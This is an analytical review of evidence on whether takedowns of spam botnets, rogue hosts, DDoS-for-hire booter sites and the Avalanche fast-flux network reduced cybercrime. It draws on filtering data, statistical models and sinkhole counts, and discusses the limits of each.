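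The 38% drop looks too large. MessageLabs credited Cutwail with only 15% to 20% of the world's spam at the time, and losing 90% of that would cut the total by at most 18%. With Cutwail's June share of 45.8%, the same loss would cut the total by 41%, so the lower share may describe Cutwail after the disconnection. Or other spammers may have used Real Host. Part of the drop could also be an ordinary weekend lull, since 1 August was a Saturday.

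Troyak, a network in Kazakhstan, was an upstream provider for rogue hosts. Six of these hosts held command servers for Zeus, a kit for stealing bank passwords that sold for $300 to $2,000, according to Krebs on Security (2010). Each buyer could run a separate botnet, so the best available measure is a count of command servers. A public list called ZeusTracker showed 249 active servers on 8 March 2010. Troyak's own providers disconnected it the next day, and the count fell to 181 and then to 149, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Provider takedown guts Zeus infrastructure*.

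Troyak was back online in less than a day, according to The Independent's *Huge 'botnet' amputated, but criminals reconnect* (2010). The Register (2010) named the new provider, RTCOMM of Moscow, and found that 30 of about 100 lost servers had reconnected. The count rose to 191 by 12 March (Prince, 2010) and then stalled. According to eWeek's *RSA Reveals Cyber-crime Infrastructure Behind Zeus Trojan*, the security company RSA found that Troyak was one of five upstream providers serving eight malware-hosting networks, and watched the networks' servers go on and offline as they tried one connection after another. CIO's *After weeklong fight, rogue ISP Troyak struggles for life* reported that a week after the first cut, Troyak's reputation was so bad that it had trouble finding any carrier, and about 180 Zeus servers were online without it.

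| Disconnection | Activity and source | Initial drop | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | All spam, Google | 70% | Four months |
| 3FN, June 2009 | All spam, Google | 30% | A third to a half of the loss regained in four weeks |
| 3FN, June 2009 | All spam, SC Media | 15% | Five days |
| 3FN, June 2009 | Newer Cutwail version, Spamhaus | 100% | A quarter of old volume after five days |
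| Real Host, August 2009 | All spam, Virus Bulletin | 38% | A few days |
| Real Host, August 2009 | Cutwail, Muncaster | 90% | 48 hours |
| Troyak, March 2010 | Zeus command servers, Infosecurity Magazine and CIO | 40% | Still 28% down after a week |

The Troyak row does not measure theft. Criminals who lost a server could also start again with newly infected computers. The security consultant Dancho Danchev told Infosecurity Magazine that this was more effective than trying to regain an old botnet.

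### Whether operators had learned from McColo

Sergeant said in June 2009 that the McColo shutdown had let spammers prepare for the loss of 3FN. They had learned to have backup command servers and not to put "all their eggs in one basket", he told Help Net Security. Spamhaus said the 3FN shutdown had little effect on total spam because it hit one family of bots, while McColo's had hit the top five or six at once.

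Spamhaus's reason is enough to explain the initial drops. Google's figures of 70% after McColo and 30% after 3FN roughly match the shares of spam that McColo's three main botnets and Cutwail had been sending. The drops could have differed this much even if the operators had changed nothing between the two shutdowns.

The size of a host's share cannot explain how quickly a particular botnet returns, though. Mega-D took about three weeks to return after the McColo shutdown and Srizbi never did, while Cutwail took between two days and a few weeks after the 3FN shutdown. Better preparation could account for this difference, but Cutwail is a poor example of operators learning from their own losses, because Stewart found that it had suffered little from the McColo shutdown. Its operators must already have had servers elsewhere in November 2008, or a working way to replace them.

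Cutwail's operators had not spread their servers out by June 2009 either. Spamhaus believed the 3FN shutdown took down most or all of the botnet's command servers, and a botnet with working servers at several hosts would not have stopped sending spam twice for more than eight hours. Two months later, the loss of Real Host cut Cutwail's output by up to 90%, so most of its servers were probably in one place again. The operators' strength was replacing servers quickly. Sergeant told eWeek that after 3FN they changed how the bots found a command server, so that the malware no longer depended on a fixed location at one provider. This suggests they learned more from 3FN than from McColo. If they lost only a day or two of spam when a host shut down, they had little reason to pay for several hosts at once.

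Clearer signs that spammers had spread their servers across hosts appear later. eWeek's *Spammers Stay Busy Despite Pushdo Botnet Hit* describes how researchers worked with hosting companies to take about two-thirds of the Pushdo botnet's servers offline. The remaining servers, at bulletproof hosts, kept it running, and its spam soon began to recover.

MessageLabs reported in September 2009 that disconnections which had once stopped botnets for weeks or months now stopped them for a few hours. The same report, summarised by its parent company Symantec (2009), shows that Cutwail had nevertheless lost its lead. Grum was sending 23.2% of all spam and Bobax 15.7%. MessageLabs said the repeated loss of hosts had weakened Cutwail and made room for newer botnets. Spam averaged 88.1% of email in the third quarter, up from 81.0% a year earlier. Bobax had lost all its command servers on 18 December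 2008, when an ordinary hosting company switched them off, and Stewart had still seen no spam from it in January 2009.

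## Statistical estimates across many takedowns

Spam fell after McColo, 3FN and Real Host lost their connections. The size and suddenness of the fall after McColo make it hard to dispute that the disconnection caused it, but Sophos could not tell the decline after 3FN went offline from ordinary variation. To separate the effect of a takedown from such variation, researchers have built statistical models that estimate how much spam, or how many attacks, to expect without a takedown, and compared those estimates with what happened.

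### Why a single drop proves little

Spam can change enormously from one week to the next for no visible reason. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of spam-sending addresses per customer rose more than 800-fold in a single week of April 2011 (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, 2015). Some ineffective takedowns will therefore appear to work. If spam fell by a fifth or more in one ordinary week out of eight, and police carried out twelve takedowns that achieved nothing, there would still be an 80% chance that a fall of that size followed at least one of them.

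The timing of takedowns makes their effects harder to estimate. Police and security companies tend to act against a botnet when it is large and conspicuous, and a botnet at its peak would probably shrink somewhat anyway. Long-term growth can also hide a takedown's effect, as it may have done after McColo, and a long-term decline can make a useless takedown look effective.

A model fitted to data from ordinary weeks can estimate how much spam normally varies and adjust for any trends specified in it. But each takedown happens only once, so if a rival gang starts a large campaign in the same week, the model cannot separate the two effects.

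### Ten years of mail to one spam trap

Edwards and his co-authors used the more than 127 billion messages that one spam trap received from 440 million internet addresses between 2005 and 2014. They matched the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries that together served over 80% of those countries' main broadband markets. The senders were therefore mostly infected computers on ordinary connections, and the command servers at rogue hosts hardly appear in the data.

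For each provider and week, the researchers divided the number of addresses that sent spam by the number of subscribers and called the result "wickedness". A provider with two million subscribers and 1,000 spam-sending addresses would score 0.05%. Dividing by subscribers makes large and small providers comparable and keeps internet growth from looking like growth in infection. The researchers counted addresses each day and averaged over the week, which reduced double counting when a home connection changed its address. Wickedness ranged from 0.00091% to 0.33% across all the providers.

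Their model predicts a provider's figure for one week, W(t), mainly from its figure for the week before:

ln W(t) = β₀ ln W(t−1) + β₁ ln R(t−1) + β₂ ln G(t−1) + β₃ ln E(t) + β₄ P(t) + β₅ ln D(t) + ε

R is an estimate of the malicious traffic that the provider's customers received from other providers, and G is the average wickedness of the other providers in its region. E is the country's economic output per person. P is the provider's average distance from other providers on the internet, and D is the number of its connections. The β coefficients are the weights on each factor, and ε is the error. The researchers assumed an error distribution in which very large jumps are fairly common, so that a few extreme weeks would not distort the results.

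The model accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but only 58% without the previous week's figure. The coefficient on that figure, β₀, was 0.994 for the years up to December 2010, so a provider's level carried over almost unchanged from week to week.

To measure takedowns, the researchers added a set of switches:

+ Σₖ Σⱼ βₖⱼ Bₖ(t−j)

The switch Bₖ(t−j) is 1 if takedown k happened j weeks before week t, and 0 otherwise. Each takedown has one switch for the week it happened and one for each of the next six weeks, all with separate coefficients. The researchers stopped at six weeks because they found no statistically significant changes after that.

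Since the model predicts a logarithm, a coefficient β corresponds to a proportional change of e^β − 1. McColo's coefficient for the first week was about −0.191, and e^−0.191 is 0.826, a fall of 17.4%. Adding the weekly coefficients and converting the sum gives the effect over several weeks. This works because β₀ is close to one, so almost all of each week's deviation carries over to the next. McColo's coefficients add up to about 0.369, and e^0.369 is 1.446, a rise of 44.6%. The weeks after the first therefore contributed +0.560, which is a 75% rise in the number of spam senders per subscriber from its low point.

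### Twelve takedowns compared

Edwards and colleagues applied this method to 12 takedowns, most of them aimed at botnets. Spamit.com, which paid spammers to advertise online pharmacies, shut itself down. In the table, a "cut" means somebody severed the link between the bots and their command servers, and a "takeover" means defenders gained control of the servers without physical access to them. When two takedowns came close together, the second row gives their combined effect under both names.

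| Takedown | Date | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | November 2008 | Cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | December 2009 | Takeover | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | March 2010 | Cut | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com | October 2010 | Closed itself | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab/Spamit.com | October 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock | March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
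| Coreflood/Rustock | April 2011 | Cut | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | Cut | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant | April 2012 | Cut | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp | June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum/Hermes-Carberp | July 2012 | Cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | January 2013 | Cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Six of the 12 takedowns reduced the concentration of spam senders in the first week. Only two of those six, Bredolab and Rustock, still showed a reduction after six weeks. Waledac produced a third lasting reduction, but it was small and appeared only later. After the other nine, the concentration ended up higher than the model predicted.

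The model has no term for anything else that happened in a particular week, so a new campaign by another gang would count as part of a takedown's effect. The estimates therefore don't establish that the Virut takedown doubled the world's spam senders. Data from 260 providers don't fix this, because the same takedown happened in the same week for all of them. The model also has up to 84 takedown coefficients (seven weeks for each of 12 takedowns), and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about four of them look significant. The researchers set the coefficients that weren't significant to zero, so a small, steady decline could be left out of the totals.

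Edwards's doctoral dissertation, *Evidence-based Cybersecurity* (2016), adds several checks on the model. He fitted it to a random two-thirds of the providers and used it to predict the rest, repeating this 10,000 times. The predictions were as accurate as those for the data used in fitting. More complex methods, including neural networks, did no better. These checks support the model's account of ordinary weeks, but they do little to test the takedown figures, because there is no comparable takedown on which to check the McColo estimate.

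The table's last three estimates, for Hermes-Carberp, Grum and Virut, are the least reliable because they come from a period when the researchers' data disagreed with Spamhaus's. After 2010, the two datasets broadly agreed until mid-2012, when Spamhaus recorded a brief rise in spam while the researchers' spam trap showed a continuing fall. The researchers attributed the difference to changes in spammers' tactics that their trap missed.

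Spam declined over these years, but Edwards and colleagues think takedowns were probably not the main reason. They used the model to estimate when the behaviour of spam changed most, and found breaks in December 2010 and June 2012. They suggest that better filtering may explain the first, and that the second may reflect stricter rules from Visa, which made it harder for spam-advertised shops to take card payments. Like the argument that takedowns reduced spam, both explanations are based on timing.

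Their results also conflict with Nadji and colleagues' optimism about seizing domain names. Edwards and colleagues object that this work studied only domain names, over periods of about two weeks, so it could have missed botnets that came back by another route. The McColo, Grum and Virut takedowns would all have looked successful in the first week.

### Whether seizing servers works better than cutting them off

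The two largest lasting reductions followed the Bredolab and Rustock takedowns, the only two operations that involved physically confiscating servers. Edwards and colleagues call this "notable", but add that the seizures may have coincided with other conditions that caused the difference. Seizure could help because it also takes away the operator's machines and data.

If the method of a takedown made no difference, two seizures would take the top two places among 12 takedowns by chance only once in 66 times. That figure overstates the evidence because the researchers noticed the pattern after they had the results. Two successful operations among 12 varied ones might happen to share any of many features, and nobody would have remarked on the features that did not fit.

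The Bredolab and Rustock seizures also came less than five months apart, on either side of December 2010, when spam began its long decline. Whatever caused that decline could have made both seizures look more effective than they were. Edwards and colleagues mention this coincidence and say they would need more data to go further.

Overlaps between events also weaken the pattern. Spamit.com closed four weeks before the Bredolab seizure, and the model cannot separate their later effects, so some of the 17.2% reduction may come from spammers who had lost a large paying customer. The authorities acted against Coreflood four weeks after the Rustock seizure, and the combined estimate ends with spam 13.8% above the expected level. If that figure describes spam at the end of May 2011, the reduction credited to Rustock had disappeared by then.

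There is even less evidence on disconnecting hosts, because McColo is the only hosting company among the 12. The 3FN, Real Host and Troyak disconnections fall within the period of the data, but the model has no terms for them. A fair test would need several seizures and several disconnections of similar size, spread over the same years, and no such set exists. The table is a reason to take seriously the idea that seizure works better, especially since the mechanism is plausible, but it cannot support an estimate of how much better.

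### Why McColo's effect seems to vanish in six weeks

Google's filters showed that spam took about four months to return to its level before McColo's disconnection. The model, however, puts spam senders at 44.6% above the expected level after six weeks, in late December 2008. If spam volume had recovered at a steady rate from a 70% drop, it would then have been at only 53% of its old level. The model also gives a drop of 17.4% in the first week, while most filtering companies measured 40% to 75%.

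Part of the difference could come from counting senders instead of messages. If McColo's botnets accounted for 17.4% of the addresses and 60% of the mail, their bots would have sent about seven times as much mail per address as other senders, which is possible because mailing programs differ greatly in speed. By late December, the average address would have had to send a little over a third as much mail as before the disconnection, which could be explained by slower botnets replacing the lost ones.

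But Edwards and colleagues write in a footnote that they also analysed messages per customer, with "essentially identical results". They do not print those results, and the footnote may refer to the general patterns in the data more than to each takedown. If it does cover McColo, messages to their trap fell much less than messages elsewhere and recovered far sooner, and the trap itself is the most likely reason for the difference.

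A single trap receives mail only from spammers whose lists include its addresses. The researchers concede that theirs might reflect the activity of a few unsophisticated gangs, although the part of their data from 2006 and 2009 agreed with industry reports. Nobody had published the trap's addresses, so spammers would have reached them mostly by guessing, and Clayton had found that mail to non-existent addresses fell far more than other spam. The trap should therefore have shown an unusually large drop. Its small drop suggests that its mail came largely from botnets that did not depend on McColo.

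New infections, which Spamhaus had predicted, could explain the rise. Edwards and colleagues similarly suggest that a takedown may push operators to look for vulnerable computers elsewhere. They found that the concentration of spam senders fell nearly everywhere after McColo's disconnection and then rose nearly everywhere. In Eastern Europe, it was lower in Belarus after six weeks but higher in Romania, Hungary and Russia. However, DiBenedetto and colleagues found fewer active spammers after the shutdown, in data from a different source, and neither group counted new infections directly.

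The expected level may also be wrong, because the model doesn't account for seasonal changes or periods of rapid growth. Google saw spam grow by about 1% a day in early 2008. Six weeks at that rate would multiply spam by 1.5, enough to turn a 17% fall into a 25% rise even if the takedown had prompted no new infections.

The mail counts are better evidence of how long the disconnection held back spam, because several companies with separate customers saw a large drop and a slow recovery. The model's figure suggests that the number of infected computers may have recovered much sooner than the volume of mail. The model's six-week limit doesn't measure how long a takedown's effect lasts, because a recovery spread over 18 weeks would consist of small weekly rises, many of them too small for the model to distinguish from noise.

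### Websites that sell attacks

Police have also acted repeatedly against booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booter subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and most customers need no technical skill. Many use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games. Researchers have measured the results of the police actions with more kinds of data than exist for spam.

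Booters commonly rely on reflectors, which are misconfigured servers that belong to other people. The booter sends a reflector a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the reflector sends a much larger reply to the victim. Replies from several hundred reflectors can overwhelm the victim's connection.

On 14 December 2022 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) seized 49 domain names belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which it had already hit in December. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped the police by testing and ranking booters beforehand, and they ran the web page to which the seized domains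 led, but they were fairly pessimistic about the results.

The researchers' records of the page included 20.7 million visits and other requests to the seized domain names. For the replacement domains, they used estimates from a web analytics company, whose figures closely tracked their own records. They also checked the booters' Telegram channels, where operators announced new addresses.

Of the 48 booters hit in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The average was 66 hours because a few took days. All 11 booters hit in May came back, which suggests that the weaker or less committed operators had already left. Their median return time was 42 hours. The nine booters hit twice had also got quicker, needing a median of one hour the second time to get a site running on a newly registered name.

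Vu and colleagues report that the returning sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, but their rounded figures of about 5,000 visits a day, down from 20,000 to 25,000, imply a drop of 75–80%. Some operators gave up, and one advertised his booter's source code for sale.

The number of attacks still recovered. The researchers used four sources, covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two of them, Hopscotch and AmpPot, are networks of decoy reflectors that record requests without passing on the flood. The third is the alerts that Netscout, a security company, collects from its customers' networks. For the fourth, the researchers visited 207 booters' websites every Monday and copied the attack counts shown there, which operators have a reason to inflate. They then fitted a regression with terms for the trend, the month and each wave of seizures. The modelled changes below are its coefficients,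 converted to percentages in the same way as those of Edwards and colleagues. UDP attacks can use reflectors, and TCP attacks mostly come directly from the attacker's machines.

| Source | Attacks per week before and after December 2022 | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | Not significant |
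| Netscout, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | Not significant | −20% |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | Not significant |

Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20–40%, lasting about six weeks at most. They found no significant effect from the May wave in any source. If the modelled reductions held on average for six weeks, the December seizures prevented between 0.8 and 2.6 weeks' worth of attacks. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% range for Hopscotch from a 3% to a 62% fall. The researchers also chose the start and end of each effect partly by testing which dates fitted best, which tends to make an effect look more certain than it is.

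The last column of the table shows a greater difficulty. There were no seizures at Christmas 2021, yet two of the sources still show falls in UDP attacks about as large as those a year later. Vu and colleagues argue that the seizures probably contributed to the December 2022 drop, because it was deeper and appeared in all four sources. They treat the measured drop as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. That seems right, because the two years of data contain only two Christmases, each with its own term in the model, which leaves no ordinary Christmas for comparison.

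Attacks recovered even though the returning sites had lost most of their visitors, so other sellers must have supplied much of the difference. The two largest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks in the self-reported counts, survived both waves but did not grow to fill the gap. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to small new booters. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other, which indicates that many users already knew where else to go.

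### The 2018 seizures

The FBI had tried the same method four years earlier, when it seized the domain names of 15 booters on 19 December 2018. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) measured the effect using traffic records from two internet providers and a large internet exchange, where many networks connect. They first bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters to learn what the traffic looked like. An attack from an ordinary subscription peaked at about 7 gigabits per second, and one from a premium subscription at about 20, a quarter of what the seller had promised.

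They then compared average daily traffic in the 30 and 40 days before the seizure with equal periods afterwards. Requests to reflectors fell steeply. Over 30 days, requests to one type of reflector, servers running a program called memcached, fell to 22.5% of their earlier level at the internet exchange and to 7.3% at the smaller of the two providers. But the researchers found no significant fall in the traffic that reflectors sent to victims, or in the number of systems under attack.

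A decline in scanning could help explain why requests fell so far while replies did not. Some requests are only scans by people looking for usable reflectors, which the researchers accepted as noise in their counts, and fewer scans would mean fewer requests even if attacks continued unchanged. The researchers may also have failed to detect smaller attacks, because they counted a system as under attack only if it received more than one gigabit per second, and the exchange saw on average just 19% of the traffic in their own test attacks. An average attack from a cheap subscription, at 1.4 gigabits per second, could therefore fall below the threshold at the exchange.

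Vu and colleagues cite earlier work that used decoy reflectors and booters' own counts and found that attacks fell for only a few weeks in 2018. They put the recovery time at about six weeks, the same as in 2022. This finding and the 2018 traffic comparison could both be correct, because decoys and traffic measurements on a few networks cover different attacks. The traffic comparison is the weaker test, since its 30- and 40-day windows after the seizure both include Christmas and the New Year and it has no earlier year for comparison.

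*DDoS Hide & Seek* describes a case that helps explain the quick returns. A seized booter came back three days later on a domain that had been registered in June 2018 and left unused. The researchers' old username and password still worked because the operator had kept the customer database when the FBI seized the original domain.

### What these seizures can tell us about hosts

Seizing a domain name disrupts an operator less than disconnecting its host, because the server keeps running. The median of 19 hours is closer to the time needed to replace a domain name, so it probably understates how long it takes to recover from losing a host.

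In another way, seizing a domain name does more damage than cutting off a host. A booter relies on a well-known name and its place in search results to attract customers, which explains why so many visitors disappeared. A botnet's operator loses no such customers when a host is cut off, so the 80–90% loss of visitors cannot be used to estimate the effect of taking down rogue hosts.

Booters also depend on several suppliers. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) separates these into advertising, attack capacity, hosting and payment, and found signs that cutting off payment through services such as PayPal could reduce the scale of the business. When PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, their revenue fell sharply and they moved to cryptocurrency, according to Vu and colleagues. Some booters also rent attack capacity to others, and automated requests from these customers to the seized sites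 fell by about 80% within a week. So one seizure may have disabled smaller sites that the police never named, or those sites may have found another supplier.

The seizures pushed operators towards other countries, as disconnections of hosts do. Companies in the United States had registered 88% of the domain names seized in December 2022 and 69% of those seized in May 2023, though the May figure covers only 13 names. The police had left one booter out of the December seizures because its hosting and domain name were both outside the United States.

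German police acted against a host that served booters in late March 2023, between the two waves. That raid would have tested more directly what happens when these sites lose their servers, but the regression has no term for it, and attacks had already returned to their earlier level by then.

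## Avalanche: infected machines counted after the 2016 operation

Avalanche was a hosting service for criminals that operated from 2008 until 30 November 2016, when police and prosecutors from 30 countries shut it down. They seized servers, arrested suspects, and seized or blocked more than 800,000 domain names that infected computers might contact for instructions. The infected computers kept looking for instructions for years, and sinkholes recorded many of their attempts. Unlike spam and attack counts, which measure what criminals did after a takedown, sinkhole counts measure how many machines criminals could have used if they had kept control of the domains.

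### What Avalanche sold

*Behind the Botnet* (Miedema, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reconstructed Avalanche's business from server copies, wiretaps and databases that German police had collected. Avalanche mainly ran phishing sites at first, and an industry body blamed it for two-thirds of all phishing attacks in the second half of 2009. It then began spreading Zeus, the password-stealing kit, and later sold the use of its network to other gangs. From 2013, more than 20 malware families relied on it. A second network recruited money mules, people who move stolen money on for the thieves.

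Customers could buy domain names for $25 to $35 each, and a server set up for their malware for $100 to $150. Avalanche also supplied proxies, machines that relay traffic so that each side connects only to the proxy. The databases list 59 customers, who stayed for an average of 168 days and spent nearly $60,000 in total. Miedema divides this by eight months to get $7,500 a month, but the records run from June 2015 to early April 2016, about ten months, so the average was closer to $6,000. Either figure is far smaller than the hundreds of millions of euros in losses mentioned in Interpol's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016), though the records may not include all of Avalanche's income.

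### How double fast flux worked

When a computer looks up a domain name, the domain name system refers it to a name server, which gives it the address. For an ordinary website, the name server and the address may both stay the same for months, so anyone can find the host and complain to it. Fast flux keeps changing the address from one hijacked machine to another, and double fast flux also keeps changing the address of the name server.

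Avalanche arranged its machines in three layers. The first consisted of other people's machines, which it had broken into by exploiting weak passwords. The second consisted of rented servers, and of the 16 that Miedema identified, only two came from the same hosting company. Behind them were Avalanche's central control server and the customers' malware servers. The system worked like this:

1. A customer orders a domain name, A. Avalanche's software checks with a registrar that A is available, registers it and deducts the price from the customer's balance. If the registrar publishes its customers' details, the software fills in false or stolen ones.
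2. Avalanche gives A two name servers, whose own names belong to another domain, B, that it has already registered.
3. Its database links A to several first-layer machines and links B's name servers to others. In Miedema's example, A has four addresses, and B uses five over its lifetime.
4. An infected computer looks up A. The domain name system refers it to one of B's name servers, which at that moment is a hijacked machine.
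5. The hijacked machine passes the question to a second-layer server, which probably consults the database, and one of A's current addresses comes back.
6. The infected computer connects to that address, which belongs to another hijacked machine. That machine relays the traffic through the second layer to the customer's malware server.

If the computer repeats the lookup later, both the name server and the address may be different. ICANN's *Avalanche botnet network taken down, 800, 000+ domains sinkholed*, a mailing-list post relaying a press report, gives the interval between changes as about five minutes.

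A complaint about an address therefore removed at most one hijacked machine, which was easy to replace. Avalanche's software checked Spamhaus's blocklists, which flagged 144 of the 916 domains in one database, and regularly sent test requests through the proxies to see whether they still worked. The tests helped Avalanche replace failed machines quickly, but Miedema points out that investigators with wiretaps on the servers could follow the requests and work out the location and role of other machines in the network.

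### The operation of 30 November 2016

The German investigation began in 2012 with complaints about ransomware, malware that locks victims' files until they pay. Prosecutors in Verden and police in Lüneburg led it. The servers they were following changed every week or two, and many of the disks they obtained were encrypted. Each wiretap needed a warrant, often from a foreign court. The FBI joined them in June 2015. By the time of the raids, German authorities had analysed more than 130 terabytes of captured data.

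According to Interpol, police arrested five people, searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers. Hosting companies took another 221 servers offline after abuse notices. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, helped coordinate the work. Shadowserver's *Avalanche* (2016) lists 20 malware families whose infrastructure the operation hit, including Nymaim, Tiny Banker and TeslaCrypt.

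The malware on victims' computers would keep looking up names from domain generation algorithms, as Srizbi had. FireEye had bought Srizbi's names until it could no longer afford them all. Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018) describes how the partners dealt with the problem on a much larger scale. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, worked out which names the malware could use over the following year. There were 832,000, under 60 top-level domains (endings such as .com) in 57 jurisdictions. At the $25 that Avalanche charged for a name, registering them all would have cost about $21 million. The partners instead asked the registries to withhold the names, using court orders where the law provided for them and voluntary cooperation elsewhere.

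Defenders could list the domain names in advance because they had reverse-engineered the algorithms that generated them and found that every input, such as the date, was predictable. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with Bedep, a malware family that computed its domain names from exchange rates, so nobody could have listed them a year ahead.

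### What the sinkholes recorded

Registries could block domain names that nobody had registered. When a criminal already held a name, the authorities seized it and pointed it at Shadowserver's sinkholes. Shadowserver counted the internet addresses that tried to connect and reported them to network owners and national computer security teams so that they could have the computers cleaned.

| Date | Domain names covered | Addresses seen | What changed |
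|---|---|---|---|
| First year, from November 2016 | 832,000 | About 100,000 a day | Andromeda left out |
| Second year, from November 2017 | 840,000 | About 1.3 million a day | Andromeda added |
| August 2018 | One more | Over 2 million a day | A missing Andromeda domain added |
| December 2018 | 854,000 | About 1.6 million a day | Third renewal |
| January 2020 | Almost 2 million, for five years | Over 2 million | Fourth renewal, in late 2019 |

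The figures come from Shadowserver, except those in the last row, for January 2020, which come from Le Pochat and colleagues. Shadowserver put the total for the first three years at over 2.4 million domains.

The first year's count is surprisingly low. Interpol had estimated that Avalanche controlled at least 500,000 infected computers a day, five times the number of addresses that reached the sinkholes. Andromeda, a malware family missing from the count, probably accounts for much of the gap. Miedema notes that Andromeda also used Avalanche, but police left it out of the 2016 operation to protect a separate investigation.

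Andromeda mainly installed other malware, and it had spread more than 80 malware families. Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017) reports that on 29 November 2017 police in Belarus arrested a suspect. The authorities also seized or shut down seven command servers in six countries and pointed 1,500 domains at sinkholes. About two million IP addresses connected to the sinkholes in the next 48 hours. The thirteenfold rise in the daily count between the first and second years therefore came from adding Andromeda to the count and doesn't show that infections were growing.

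A single domain had a similar effect in 2018. One of Andromeda's .ru domains had been unavailable since an earlier operation, so defenders had never been able to point it at a sinkhole. When it came back on sale in August, Shadowserver bought it, and more than two million further addresses tried to connect. Any other buyer could have taken over those machines instead. Shadowserver then lost the domain in October and November because of a mistaken abuse report in Russia. During those weeks, bots that contacted only that domain would have disappeared from the count even though no one had cleaned them. Shadowserver regained the domain by December but does not say whether criminals got hold of it in the meantime.

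### Why addresses are a poor measure of crime prevented

These figures count IP addresses, not computers, as did FireEye's count for Srizbi. Suppose 1,000 infected home computers each get a new address at noon every day, while 200 infected office computers share one address. A sinkhole would record 2,001 addresses for these 1,200 machines in a day and 8,001 in a week. The total depends on the length of the count as well as the number of infections, which may be why Shadowserver's figures for the second year differ. The same 2018 report gives 1.3 million addresses a day in one place and 2.5 million in another, and the higher figure may come from the busy first days.

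Even an exact count of infected computers would not measure how many crimes the operation stopped. Some machines might have sat unused, while others could have infected whole companies with ransomware. A computer that contacts a sinkhole may also carry other malware that still works. Shadowserver warned in 2016 that the victims were "still infected" and probably vulnerable to further malware. A gang that lost its old bots could also infect new computers with malware that never contacts the sinkhole. Estimating how many crimes the operation stopped would require records of thefts or ransom payments and an estimate of what would have happened without it.

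The sinkhole count gives a rough idea of how many machines criminals could regain control of if defenders lost the domain names. It also helps show whether victims are cleaning their computers, provided that the set of sinkholed names stays the same. Shadowserver called the decline in Andromeda infections "disappointingly slow".

### Sorting criminal names from innocent ones

An algorithm that generates hundreds of thousands of domain names will sometimes produce one that is already registered. Nymaim's algorithm generated arbres.com, from the French word for trees. Some malware also contained real domains its makers had copied in, such as that of the car rental company Sixt. Prosecutors had to decide whether to seize each registered domain.

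The 2017 and 2018 lists together held about 1.7 million domain names, of which only 5,729 were registered. Le Pochat and colleagues removed 1,771 that belonged to security organisations' existing sinkholes. Prosecutors had sorted the remaining 3,958 by hand, judging 2,411 innocent and 1,547 malicious, and the researchers used these decisions to train a program to do the same.

To identify criminal domains, the researchers relied on 36 features drawn from existing records, including how long somebody had held the name, whether it had ever hosted a website and whether the owner's phone number was valid. They could not look for names registered in batches, a usual sign of spam, because a botnet operator needs only one at a time. They also could not wait to see a name in use, because investigators wanted to take it before any bot contacted it. They avoided visiting the sites, which might have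 alerted the criminals. The age of the registration was the most useful feature, since criminals tended to register names shortly before they needed them. A criminal could defeat this test by registering names years ahead, but would have to pay for them in the meantime.

A program trained on the 2017 decisions matched the prosecutors' decisions on 84.3% of the 2018 names, though calling every name innocent would have been right 72% of the time. Criminals and ordinary owners had changed their habits in a year. People then classified a random 15% of the 2018 names to help train the program, and also checked the names with the least certain classifications. This raised accuracy to 97.6% and still saved 66.2% of the manual work. Having people check only the uncertain names gave 97.3% accuracy and saved 70.3% of the work.

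The combined method missed 2.6% of malicious names and wrongly flagged 2.3% of innocent ones. Applied to all 1,416 names from 2018, those rates would leave about ten criminal names untouched and take about 23 innocent ones from their owners. An owner may lose a website or email for a long time, because getting a seized domain back can be slow and confusing. A missed name can be worse, since a gang needs only one to regain control of every computer that looks for it, though not every missed name would have let a gang revive its botnet. The 97.6% accuracy figure therefore makes the method sound safer than it is.

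If investigators tolerated an error rate of only 0.5%, the program could decide just 35.7% of the names, and they would have to sort the rest themselves. The researchers measured accuracy by assuming that the prosecutors were right, but they acknowledge that people make mistakes when they repeat such decisions thousands of times. When investigators used the program in the actual operation in 2019, it reduced the manual work by 76.9%, leaving people to examine roughly 1,400 of the 5,998 names.

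### Where the customers and the operator went

Nobody appears to have measured where Avalanche's customers went. The seized databases could have helped, but they identified customers only by login names that the service seems to have assigned, with no contact details. Miedema therefore could not match most accounts to a malware family, and the records end on the day of the raids.

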